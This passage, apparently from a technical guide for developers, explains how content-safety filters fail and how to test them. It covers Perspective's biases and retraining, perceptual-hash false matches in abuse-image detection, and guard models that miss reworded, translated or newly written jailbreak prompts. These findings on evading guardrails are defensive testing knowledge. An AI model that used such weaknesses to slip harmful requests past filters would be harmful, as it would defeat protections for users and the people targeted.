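Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as non-toxic examples. To check the result, its researchers inserted different terms into otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores. Rieder and Skop report that this approach worked well for the chosen terms but offered no assurance about groups not on the list. A developer can run the same kind of check on any filter in an afternoon, using the names of groups that use the product.

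Perspective also flagged African-American English disproportionately often. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published too little about its raters for outsiders to tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused this measured bias. Perspective's documentation recommended a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 for removing text from training data, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. However, a higher threshold also leaves more toxic text in the data.

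The quality of the scores varied by language too. Perspective supported 18 languages, and Jigsaw used machine-translated English comments for languages with few labelled comments. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 for all languages would block the English insult, pass the Hindi one and raise extra false alarms for German speakers.

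### When the provider retrains the model

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded insults change. But users could not choose which version scored their text, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 pieces of web text that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. They compared its original scores, from before September 2020, with new ones from February 2023. They report that the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell by 49%, although the counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, imply 46%. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

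Part of this fall probably comes from how the dataset was sampled. It contains equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's old scale, although high scores are presumably rare on the web. Such a sample will include many sentences that the old model overrated, and almost any new model would score those lower. The fall may have been smaller on a filter's ordinary traffic.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old. These outputs had not been selected by their scores. Thirteen models' results changed, most of them only slightly. The largest change was in an OpenAI model's share of toxic outputs, which fell from 10.7% to 9.0% and moved the model from 35th place to 23rd.

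Even modest changes in a classifier's scores matter for a filter because the developer's threshold stays fixed. The filter may start to miss prompts it used to block, even though neither the traffic nor the developer's code has changed. Developers could detect such a change by rescoring the same stored texts at regular intervals.

### Grading a model with the filter that cleaned its data

Developers often used Perspective twice on the same language model, first to remove toxic text from its training data and then to measure how toxic its outputs were. The measurement is meant to check the filtering, but it can't detect errors that Perspective makes in both steps.

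Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 hateful documents, of which 600 use open insults and 400 express the same contempt politely. The classifier removes the 600 and keeps the 400. A model trained on the remaining text may then produce polite contempt but few insults. When the developer scores the model's outputs with the same classifier, it flags almost none of them, so the filtering appears to have worked. The score would look just as good if the collection had contained 4,000 politely hateful documents, because the classifier doesn't detect them.

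The harmless documents that the classifier removed are just as hard to notice. If the classifier removed a lot of African-American English, the model may understand that dialect less well, but a toxicity score doesn't measure understanding, so someone would have to test the model on the dialect directly.

The choice of test prompts can add to the circularity. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective had classified as toxic, then uses Perspective to score the completions. Kinds of abuse that Perspective can't detect are therefore unlikely to be among the prompts, and wouldn't be counted as toxic if they appeared in the completions. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Perspective to grade model outputs in the tool's last year, while acknowledging that other studies have found it biased.

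Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations wherever possible. For a safety filter, the labeled sample has to include texts with low scores, because checking only flagged texts will reveal the filter's false alarms but none of its misses.

### Replacing Perspective

Perspective goes offline after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that Perspective handles almost two billion requests a day from more than 1,000 partners. In its closure notice, Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one.

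Perspective's faults were unusually easy to find because Jigsaw released training data, technical papers and its own bias tests. Hartmann and colleagues warn that comparable evidence doesn't exist for closed competitors, so its long list of published faults doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its replacements. In tests on real social media posts, Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still outperformed academic models.

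Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective. Developers can run it on their own computers and keep the same version indefinitely, so it can't be retrained without their knowledge. But it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers only seven languages. Its documentation warns that it may score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". An earlier comparison in *Why So Toxic?* suggests that switching might change little. ToxicBert, an open classifier, agreed with Perspective on 96.1% of chatbot replies, with about the same recall but lower precision.

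OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and has thirteen fixed categories. Hartmann and colleagues object that it again makes developers depend on one company, because OpenAI can change the model behind the endpoint's default name without involving them.

Many forums are switching to general language models. On Discourse's support site, staff recommend a feature that sends posts to a language model with instructions for the particular community. One user complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough and was advised to try a newer version. Forums can easily adapt the filter by changing the instructions, but changing the model can alter the filter's decisions as much as Perspective's retraining did.

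Guard models that apply a written policy suit dangerous requests better, since the policy can describe the danger instead of the tone. The non-profit behind ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* has recently added several open models of this kind to its collection, including Mistral's Shieldstral and Musubi's PolicyLM, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in several policy categories at once. Whoever writes the policy then has to define what counts as dangerous. Guard models can also become less accurate as language changes. In *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and another guard model were substantially less accurate on newly coined Chinese insults than on ordinary test cases.

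Developers can also train their own small classifier. Google's guidance describes fine-tuning one of its Gemma models on 200 examples from a hate-speech dataset, which gave an F1 of 0.80. This suggests a few hundred labelled examples can be enough for a narrow category, though the test examples came from the same dataset.

The old threshold won't carry over to any new tool, because a score of 0.7 means something different in each one. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, including ToxicChat. A developer can run the new tool on some of these texts and find the threshold at which it flags the same share as Perspective did at the old threshold. This keeps the moderators' workload steady, but it also keeps the filter about as strict as it was with Perspective. If the filter protects a chatbot, it makes more sense to set the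 threshold using labelled prompts from the product.

When Perspective shuts down, requests to it will fail, and some applications that still use it may then let every text through. Developers can check for this beforehand by blocking the connection in a test environment and sending a message that the filter normally flags.

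## Using hash and sequence matching to block known material

Matching relies on a list of items that people have already judged harmful, so it is the most reliable of the four borrowed tools on known material and close to useless on anything else.

The best-known image matchers were designed to find copies of known child sexual abuse images. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA for this purpose in 2009, and Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021. A developer who expects such a tool to catch new photographs or the output of an image generator is using it for a job it wasn't designed to do.

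### Exact and perceptual hashes

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and the same file always produces the same hash. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies, and with a secure one, false matches are so rare that a developer can ignore them. But altering a single pixel gives an image a new hash, according to *Our Methodology and Data Standards* from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and assesses abuse images. A photo also stops matching when a website compresses it.

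A perceptual hash is meant to survive such changes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes a simple version. The program first normalises the image by converting it to greyscale and shrinking it. It then extracts features, in this case the average brightness of each square in a grid. A square gets a 1 if it is brighter than the average of all squares and a 0 if it is darker. To compare two images, the program counts the positions at which their hashes differ and declares a match if this distance is within a threshold. Unlike most other filters, this one therefore flags low scores rather than high ones.

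Suppose a three-by-three grid has brightness values of 200, 190 and 60 in the top row, 180, 90 and 50 in the middle, and 170, 80 and 40 at the bottom. The average is about 118, so the hash is 110 100 100. Brightening the whole image by 20 also raises the average by 20, so the hash stays the same. A white logo that raises the bottom right value to 160 changes only the last digit, so the distance between the two hashes is 1.

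Real systems use more detail. PhotoDNA also divides the image into squares, but it measures the edges in each one and produces a hash of 1,152 bits. Meta's PDQ breaks the image into waves of light and dark. NeuralHash uses a neural network to extract features and produces a hash of only 96 bits.

All of these hashes describe how a whole picture looks rather than what it shows. In the example, any picture that is bright and dark in the same places gets the same hash, whatever its subject. Ofcom notes that two similar photos of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photos of the same hamburger should not. An image embedding should place photos of both hamburgers close together.

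### A test on 202,599 face photos

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often PhotoDNA and NeuralHash wrongly match different pictures in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026). They used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, partly because abuse images often contain faces. They compared the hashes of every pair of photos and checked by eye whether the matching photos looked alike.

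Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's algorithm or its matching threshold. The researchers ran the tool using leaked code and report, after discussions with Microsoft, that their results hold for the version now in use. They based their threshold on earlier research that recommended a distance between 150 and 175. A 1,152-bit hash can hold 144 numbers from 0 to 255, and the distance between two hashes is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. If every number differed by 12.5, the distance would be 150.

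| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False collisions (different photos that match) | 1 | 32 |
| Share of similar photos missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |

The earlier research reported no false matches at these thresholds and found more than 99% of copies. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found their first false match at a distance of 144.

The miss rates probably overstate how often PhotoDNA fails to match true copies. The researchers identified at least 4,629 photos that duplicated or closely resembled another, and they counted different shots of a person in nearly the same pose as similar. PhotoDNA is designed to find copies of a single photograph, so failing to match two separate shots isn't clearly an error. The study doesn't report a miss rate for true copies alone.

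NeuralHash produced 12 false collisions on the same photos. Blurring raised the count to 126 at medium blur and 270 at high blur, presumably because it removes details that distinguish faces. Without blurring, NeuralHash missed 64.7% of the similar photos, but the researchers counted only identical hashes as matches. Apple's design also accepted near matches, which would catch more copies and cause more false matches. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their NeuralHash results.

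On a set of images without people, neither tool produced any false collisions. The difference arises because face photos are so alike. Each bit of a good hash should be 1 about half the time. For the images without people, every bit of NeuralHash was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For the unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and 61 did for the most blurred faces. Many bits also tended to agree with each other. A bit that is nearly always 1, or that repeats another bit, does little to distinguish two photos, so the hash of a face contains much less information than its length suggests.

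### From collisions to false alarms

The study reports false collisions as a share of the photos in the set, 0.001% at the lower threshold and 0.03% at the higher one. The chance that one comparison produces a false match applies to a filter, but these rates don't apply directly, because the researchers compared every photo with every other, while a filter compares each upload with a reference list.

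Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel express this chance as an effective length, the number of perfectly random, independent bits that would collide equally often. After they removed the 4,629 similar photos, 197,970 remained. At a threshold of 175, 64 of those photos were involved in a false collision, or about 0.032%. Each photo had 197,969 others to collide with, so the chance per comparison is 0.032% divided by 197,969, or about 1 in 600 million. A random hash of 29.2 bits would do the same, since 2 to the power of 29.2 is about 617 million. For a list of L hashes and an effective length of n bits, the chance that a harmless face photo matches something on the list is roughly:

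**P(false match) ≈ L / 2ⁿ**

With one million hashes on the list, the chance that a new face photo falsely matches one of them is 1,000,000 / 617,000,000, or about 0.16%. At a threshold of 150, the effective length is 34.2 bits and the chance is about 0.005%. If people upload a million face photos a day, the filter would raise about 1,600 false alarms a day at the higher threshold and about 50 at 150.

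False alarms grow in proportion to the list, and real lists are longer than this. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *All-time hash data*, its list had 3,224,085 entries at the end of 2025, of which 3,049,074 were images. At that size, the formula gives a false match for about 1 in 200 face photos at a threshold of 175 and 1 in 6,400 at 150. These rates are probably somewhat too high. An image that differs by one pixel gets its own entry, so the list may include several versions of the same picture, which would mostly match the same uploads. The foundation added 317,101 entries in 2025, increasing the list by about 11%, so a service that never changes its threshold can expect more false matches every year.

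Known abuse images are rare even compared with what other safety filters look for. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a review of companies' voluntary searches for abuse material, reports that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse, about 2.7 per million. At that base rate, for every six million face photos, raising the threshold from 150 to 175 would catch about one more known image and cause more than 9,000 extra false alarms. Because a false accusation of this kind can harm an innocent person, the lower threshold looks clearly better, even with its higher miss rate.

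### How far the estimate can be trusted

The estimate for the lower threshold is based on a single collision. When a test finds one rare event, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true rate could be 40 times lower than the estimate or more than five times higher. The 32 collisions at the higher threshold give a much more precise estimate for this set of photos.

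It is unclear whether either number applies to abuse images. CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits of celebrities, more than 70% of them white. Two such portraits resemble each other more than a typical family photo resembles an abuse image, so the rate on real uploads is probably lower. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that real material may give somewhat lower error rates. They asked organisations with access to abuse images to help them test this, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

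Data from LinkedIn also suggest that the rate in practice is lower. LinkedIn told the European Commission that it had processed over 22 million images from the EU in 2024 and identified one as abuse. If a quarter of those images showed faces and were checked against a list of one million hashes, the study's estimates would imply about 8,900 false matches at a threshold of 175, or 280 at 150. LinkedIn has people audit matches and doesn't report how many they reject, so its figures don't disprove the estimate, but it would be strange for a company to tolerate thousands of false matches for every real image.

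### One in 50 billion

Companies and governments usually quote a far lower error rate. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) told the US Congress that PhotoDNA, which Farid had helped to develop, had an expected error rate of about 1 in 50 billion. The testimony gives no method. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote requirements that Farid, Microsoft and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children drew up in 2008, before the tool existed. One was to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. In 2025 the European Commission still described the rate as an estimate "on the basis of testing", but cited only the testimony. The figure seems to have started as a design target and, through repetition, come to be treated as a test result.

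The claimed rate of 1 in 50 billion could apply to each comparison between two images or to each image a service checks. If it applies to each comparison, the claim is compatible with the new study's result at a threshold of 150. The study's 197,970 photos form about 19.6 billion pairs, and one false match among them can't rule out a true rate of 1 in 50 billion. At a threshold of 175, the measured rate is about 80 times the claimed one. But the wording of the 2008 requirement refers to images, and a service compares each image with its entire list. With a million hashes on the list, even a rate of 1 in 50 billion per comparison means a false match for 1 in 50,000 images. If the claim applies to each image, the study's estimate at a threshold of 150 is about 2.5 million times the claimed rate for a list of that size.

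A company with access to a real hash list could fairly easily test the claimed false-match rate per comparison. Checking 150,000 varied, harmless photos against a million hashes would take 150 billion comparisons. If none produced a false match, that would be good evidence that the rate is at or below 1 in 50 billion for photos of that kind.

Farid used the figure to argue that classifiers were far from good enough for automatic moderation. In his testimony, he compared it with the 91% accuracy of a Facebook system that distinguished pictures of broccoli from pictures of marijuana, and concluded that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude. The comparison is unfair because PhotoDNA can't do that task. It would recognise a known photo of marijuana but miss every new one. The classifier result is also from 2019 and doesn't show what such systems can do now.

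### What companies report

Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) reports that the company took action on about 1.5 million images and videos in 2024 after its matching technology detected them in private messages involving EU users. Users appealed about 76,900 of these decisions. Meta restored about 1,800 items, or 0.12% of those it had acted on.

Meta's figure is the share of flagged items that turned out to be harmless, so it corresponds to a precision of up to 99.88%. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call it a false-positive rate and consider it in line with their estimates, including the 0.16% above, but those estimates are of the share of harmless photos that a filter would flag. If Meta had scanned ten billion harmless items to find those 1.5 million, 1,800 errors would be a false-positive rate of about 0.00002%. Meta doesn't report how many items it scanned, so nobody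 outside the company can work out the real rate.

Meta's figure is also a minimum, because it includes only errors that users successfully appealed. Users appealed about 5% of the decisions, and some innocent people may not have known how to appeal or may have been too frightened to try. Meta has reviewers audit a daily sample of matches. The results would be better evidence than the appeals, but Meta's report doesn't include them.

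Google's figures are more informative because they come from human review. In 2024, its hash matching flagged 1,834 items under the same EU rules, and reviewers could not confirm 10 of them, or 0.54%. The year before, they could not confirm 18 of 1,576. Precision above 99% on such rare material requires an extremely low false-positive rate, far below the study's estimates for face photos. Google may use stricter thresholds, or most of its matches may be exact copies.

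These results apply only to known material. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, also tries to detect new abuse images and adults who approach children for sex. It told the European Commission that its moderators took no action in 20% of these flagged cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024. The services differ too much for a close comparison, but it makes sense that recognising a listed image is easier than judging a new one.

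### Waiting for several matches

In 2021, Apple proposed that phones compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. To allow for occasional false matches, the system would have let Apple decrypt and review matching photos only after an account had accumulated enough of them. Apple's engineers said in public presentations that the threshold would be about 30 matches. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

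The study's results allow a rough check. For unblurred faces, NeuralHash has an effective length of 30.7 bits, so each face photo has about a 0.06% chance of falsely matching a list of one million hashes. Someone with 10,000 face photos should expect about six false matches. If the matches are independent, the chance of 30 or more is indeed about one in a trillion. But for someone with 20,000 face photos, the chance rises to about four in a million.

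False matches would be a bigger problem in real photo libraries, because they don't occur independently. If one photo from a birthday party matches an entry on the list, several similar shots taken a few seconds later may match it too. Counting each entry only once would help. The rule would also miss some abuse, since an account with 20 known abuse images would never reach the threshold. Apple withdrew the proposal after strong criticism over privacy and security, although NeuralHash remains on its devices.

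A developer can still use the idea for more severe responses to a flag. The service could refuse an upload and have a person review it after one match, but suspend the account automatically only after matches with several different entries.

### Why matching misses new images

The reference list can include an image only after someone has found it, assessed it and computed its hash. Until then, the filter will normally let it through, however obvious the abuse is. This was already a problem with photographs, and it is why Google added the classifier that flagged a father's medical photos of his son. Image generators make the problem much more serious, because each run can produce a new picture.

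The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total rose by only 14%. Together, these figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third. A developer who checks only still images would therefore miss videos, the fastest-growing part of the problem.

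The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation recorded that year. The count includes only images that analysts found, and the foundation believes that much of this material stays on private devices or in encrypted channels. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

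When analysts judge an AI-generated image to be indistinguishable from a photograph, they add it to the same hash list as real photographs, and services can then block copies of it. This is useful to social networks, where people share generated images just as they share photographs. It hardly helps the company that runs the image generator, because the generator's outputs are new by design and a hash filter would catch little except near copies of known pictures. Testing the filter on images from the list would not reveal this weakness, since the filter would catch almost all of them.

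Detecting new images takes a classifier, and the published error rates need careful reading. The European Commission repeats a claim by the child-safety organisation Thorn that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But 99% precision doesn't imply a 0.1% false-positive rate, and both can be true only if at least 9% of the tested images show abuse. On a service where three images in a million show abuse, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every three abuse images the classifier could catch.

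### Where matching works well

People upload the same abuse images again and again for years. Farid reports that PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports to the National Center in 2018. Blocking these copies spares the children in them, many of whom are now adults, the further harm that each new viewer causes. It also spares moderators from seeing the same images repeatedly. An AI company that accepts image uploads faces the same problem as a social network and can use the same hash lists.

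Hash matching is also useful for checking training data, because much of it comes from the public web, where known images circulate. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to known abuse images, found largely through hash matching. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-safety organisations. A cleaned dataset may still include abuse images that nobody had assessed at the time, so it makes sense to repeat the check with a newer list before each training run.

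False matches do much less harm in training data than in uploads. If a filter wrongly drops 0.16% of the face photos in a dataset, the model will hardly be worse and nobody will lose an account. A developer can therefore use a looser threshold for training data, provided a person checks each match before anyone reports it to the police.

In either case, the developer usually has to choose the list before the hash function. Ofcom notes that nobody knows how to convert a list from one perceptual hash to another. Switching hash functions means recomputing every hash from the original images, which most companies cannot legally possess. The organisations that maintain the lists also restrict who can use them. In 2025, 54 members subscribed to the Internet Watch Foundation's hash lists.

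A developer can't test recall on the original images because they are illegal to hold, but can use harmless photos instead. The developer adds the hashes of a thousand ordinary photos to a separate test list, runs the photos through the resizing and compression that the product applies to uploads, and counts how many still match. This tests whether matching survives ordinary processing, but doesn't test it against deliberate attempts to avoid detection.

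Faces and pictures with few features collide most easily, so they are worth checking for false matches. Meta's PDQ computes a quality score with each hash to identify images that are mostly plain background, so that a service can ignore those matches or send them to a reviewer. Exact matches with a secure cryptographic hash need much less checking, so a service can run both kinds of hash and act faster on the exact matches. Even then, a wrong entry in the list will flag every copy of a harmless image. An outsider can rarely find such an entry, because a hash doesn't show why someone added it.

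### Matching text and DNA sequences

Developers use the same approach to stop a language model from reciting its training data, which may include private details or copyrighted text. The filter compares the model's output with the training text and blocks any shared run of words above a set length. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every such run, but the models still produced memorised passages in slightly altered form. A filter that checks for matching runs of 50 words will miss a passage that differs from the original by one word in every 30, even though a reader would still recognise it. A shorter limit would catch more near copies, but it would also block stock phrases and standard legal wording. The filter therefore gives reasonable protection against exact copying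 but does not reliably keep private information private.

Companies that make DNA to order screen in a similar way, by comparing each order with known sequences of concern. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that screening tools missed AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins more often than the originals, and that updated tools caught most of the redesigned versions.

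## Testing a filter against rewording, translation and real traffic

The same test procedure works for any filter that produces a score. For an image filter, resizing and compression replace rewording. The procedure starts by running harmless traffic to set the threshold, because every later result depends on it.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

The developer sets the threshold on a random sample of the product's own traffic, as for a perplexity filter. At a base rate of 0.5%, a sample of 10,000 prompts will include about 50 harmful ones, and a good filter will give many of them very high scores. If the tolerable false-positive rate is 0.1%, only about ten harmless prompts may exceed the threshold, so counting the harmful ones as harmless would push it far too high. Instead of labelling all 10,000 prompts, the developer can read them from the highest score downwards, set aside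 the harmful ones, and put the threshold just below the score of the tenth harmless prompt.

Ten prompts are still a weak basis for a threshold, because the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 prompts and 100 harmless ones above the threshold, the range narrows to roughly 0.08% to 0.12%.

The developer then needs a second sample, not used to choose the threshold, to check the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 harmless items is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A developer who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no false alarms, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of items, so for 300 items it is about 1%.

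Some well-known benchmarks are too small to measure low false-positive rates. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% has a 37% chance of flagging none of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, and one with a rate of 3% has a 5% chance. A single false alarm among the 100 is consistent with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from a few hundred to about 54,000 false alarms a day in the million-prompt example. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of guardrails, used 10,327 harmless prompts from datasets kept out of training. That is enough to check a rate of 0.1%, which should produce about ten false alarms.

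Estimating recall takes fewer items because an error of a few percentage points usually matters less there. The margin of error at 95% confidence is at most about 10 points with 100 harmful items and 5 points with 400. These rules assume independent items, and ten rewordings of one prompt provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

The harmless prompts that a filter is most likely to flag are rare in random traffic, so they need their own test set. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged more than 10% of them when it checked only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also checked the answer.

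The harmless sample is worth storing, because a later change can make the threshold wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied filters that read the internal activations of the model they protect. They set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% and then replaced the model with an updated version. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who monitored only AUC would have missed the increase. In the first nine cases, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1%.

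### Rewording the same request

To test a filter against rewording, the developer takes some harmful prompts that it catches and some harmless ones that it passes, and writes several rewordings of each. People should check that every rewording keeps the original meaning. The developer then counts how often the filter's verdict changes, separately for the two groups, because a changed verdict is a miss if the prompt is harmful and a false alarm if it is harmless.

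In November 2025, Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, published a test of this kind on six guard models: a small and a large version each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They reworded chatbot answers rather than users' prompts. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from a hate-speech dataset, reworded its answers, and then judged which rewordings kept the meaning. An answer counted as flipped if at least one of its rewordings got a different verdict. The researchers also repeated the test with styles such as legal language and pirate talk:

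| Verdict on the original answer | Flips, ordinary rewordings | Flips, unusual styles |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 36–75% | 20–85% |
| Uncertain | 24–83% | 69–91% |
| Confidently safe | 0.06–0.8% | 6–49% |

The ranges cover the six models. Ordinary rewording rarely made a model falsely flag an answer it had confidently passed. But for at least a third of the answers a model had confidently flagged, it passed at least one reworded version.

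These rates probably overstate how unreliable the models are. The rates for confidently unsafe answers include round fractions such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so these groups were probably small. Counting an answer as flipped if any of its rewordings flips also makes the result depend on the number of rewordings. If each rewording has an independent 10% chance of flipping, an answer with five rewordings is counted as flipped 41% of the time, and one with 20 is counted as flipped 88% of the time. It is therefore best to also report the share of individual rewordings that flip.

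A more serious problem is that some rewordings changed the meaning. When the researchers tested their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. One published example turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard scored the first as probably unsafe and the second as probably safe, which is reasonable because the meaning changed.

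Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to be more consistent. For each set of rewordings, they computed a target score and fine-tuned the model to score every rewording close to it, which required no human labels. Using the set's average score as the target reduced flips a lot, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a labelled benchmark fell. The researchers therefore chose a target that depended on how the scores were distributed. If a few rewordings scored as much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few scored as much less safe, it was the 75th percentile, and otherwise it was usually the 40th.

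With this target, the models' average flip rates fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy rose slightly for five of the six. The averages give equal weight to the three groups in the table, so they are not the share of all answers that flip. The failed first attempt also shows why testers should treat a low flip rate as good only if recall is acceptable, since a filter that passes everything never changes its verdict.

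### Translation and tone

The developer should translate the same prompts into each language that users write in, then compare the filter's result for each translation with its result for the original. If the prompts differed between languages, a difference in results could come from either the language or the content. Harmless prompts should be translated too, because a filter that flags unfamiliar text will have high recall in a new language but also an unacceptable number of false alarms.

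Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Meta's Prompt Guard let through all of the prompts, the original Llama Guard 95%, WildGuard 80%, and GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before its verdict, 35%. WildGuard missed only 3% of a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, but those were different prompts, so the gap does not measure the effect of translation alone. The language model behind the filters gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the Bengali prompts when no filter was used, so the missed prompts would have done less harm than the pass rates suggest. Like similarity filters that use an English reference list, guardrails need to be tested separately in each language.

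A change of tone can affect a filter as much as a change of language. In the test by Pinneri and Louizos, unusual styles, such as pirate speech, caused far more flips among confidently safe answers than ordinary rewording did. Training on ordinary rewordings reduced these flips for three of the models and increased them for the other three. For the larger Granite Guardian, they rose from 19% to 27%. Few products have many users who write like pirates, so a developer would learn more from testing styles that appear in the product's own logs, such as teenage slang, clinical notes or text dictated to a phone.

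### Holding out attack families and later dates

Developers often split labelled data at random, using most of it to build the filter and the rest to test it. This gives misleading results when the data contains near-duplicates. Suppose a dataset combines each of 100 jailbreak templates with ten different requests, and the developer puts a random fifth of the 1,000 prompts in the test set. For any test prompt, the chance that the nine others with the same template are all in the test set too is about one in two million. Practically every test prompt will therefore have a near-duplicate in the training data or on the reference list, and the test will measure how well the filter recognises templates it has already seen.

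The remedy is to keep all variants of an attack, called a family, on the same side of the split. For example, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes, used 18 of its 60 question families in each subject to calibrate scoring and kept the other 42 for the published results.

A developer can still choose the wrong kind of family. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical dataset whose creators held out whole families of examples. No test example appeared word for word in the training set and no family appeared in both sets, but all 114,321 test examples contained a phrase that was also in the training set. Since the label depended on the phrase, the test was worthless. An automatic check had recorded the overlap from the start, but nobody read that line of the output.

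Holding out a whole dataset is stricter, because prompts from one source share formatting and style as well as templates. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. With random splits, AUC was above 0.99 for every model. When Fomin tested each dataset with a classifier that had seen none of it, AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could do well on random splits by recognizing which dataset a text came from.

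A classifier trained on some of the emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. A classifier that had never seen any Enron emails wrongly flagged 17.4%. The two samples were different, but a developer whose product handles a kind of text the classifier wasn't trained on should expect a similar rise in false alarms.

A held-out dataset can still contain a kind of attack that the classifier saw in training. Fomin's benchmark had two datasets of plain harmful requests. The classifier caught 71% of these requests when its training data included the other dataset, but only 45% when Fomin held out both. The lower figure is a better guide to how the filter would handle a kind of attack missing from its training data.

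Splitting the data by date is a more natural way to test a filter against new attacks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector they trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. For part of the dataset, they sampled each day's jailbreaks by popularity on a website, so popular old ones could keep reappearing. This is realistic, since people do copy old jailbreaks, but the detector presumably missed well over 5.5% of the new ones.

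Newly written prompts also avoid leaks, provided they are the same kind as the old ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on published prompts and on 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while one version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the larger drop. Young suggests that the published prompts may have been in the models' training data. However, many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may have been harder. Only ten of the new prompts were harmless, which is too few to measure the false alarm rate reliably.

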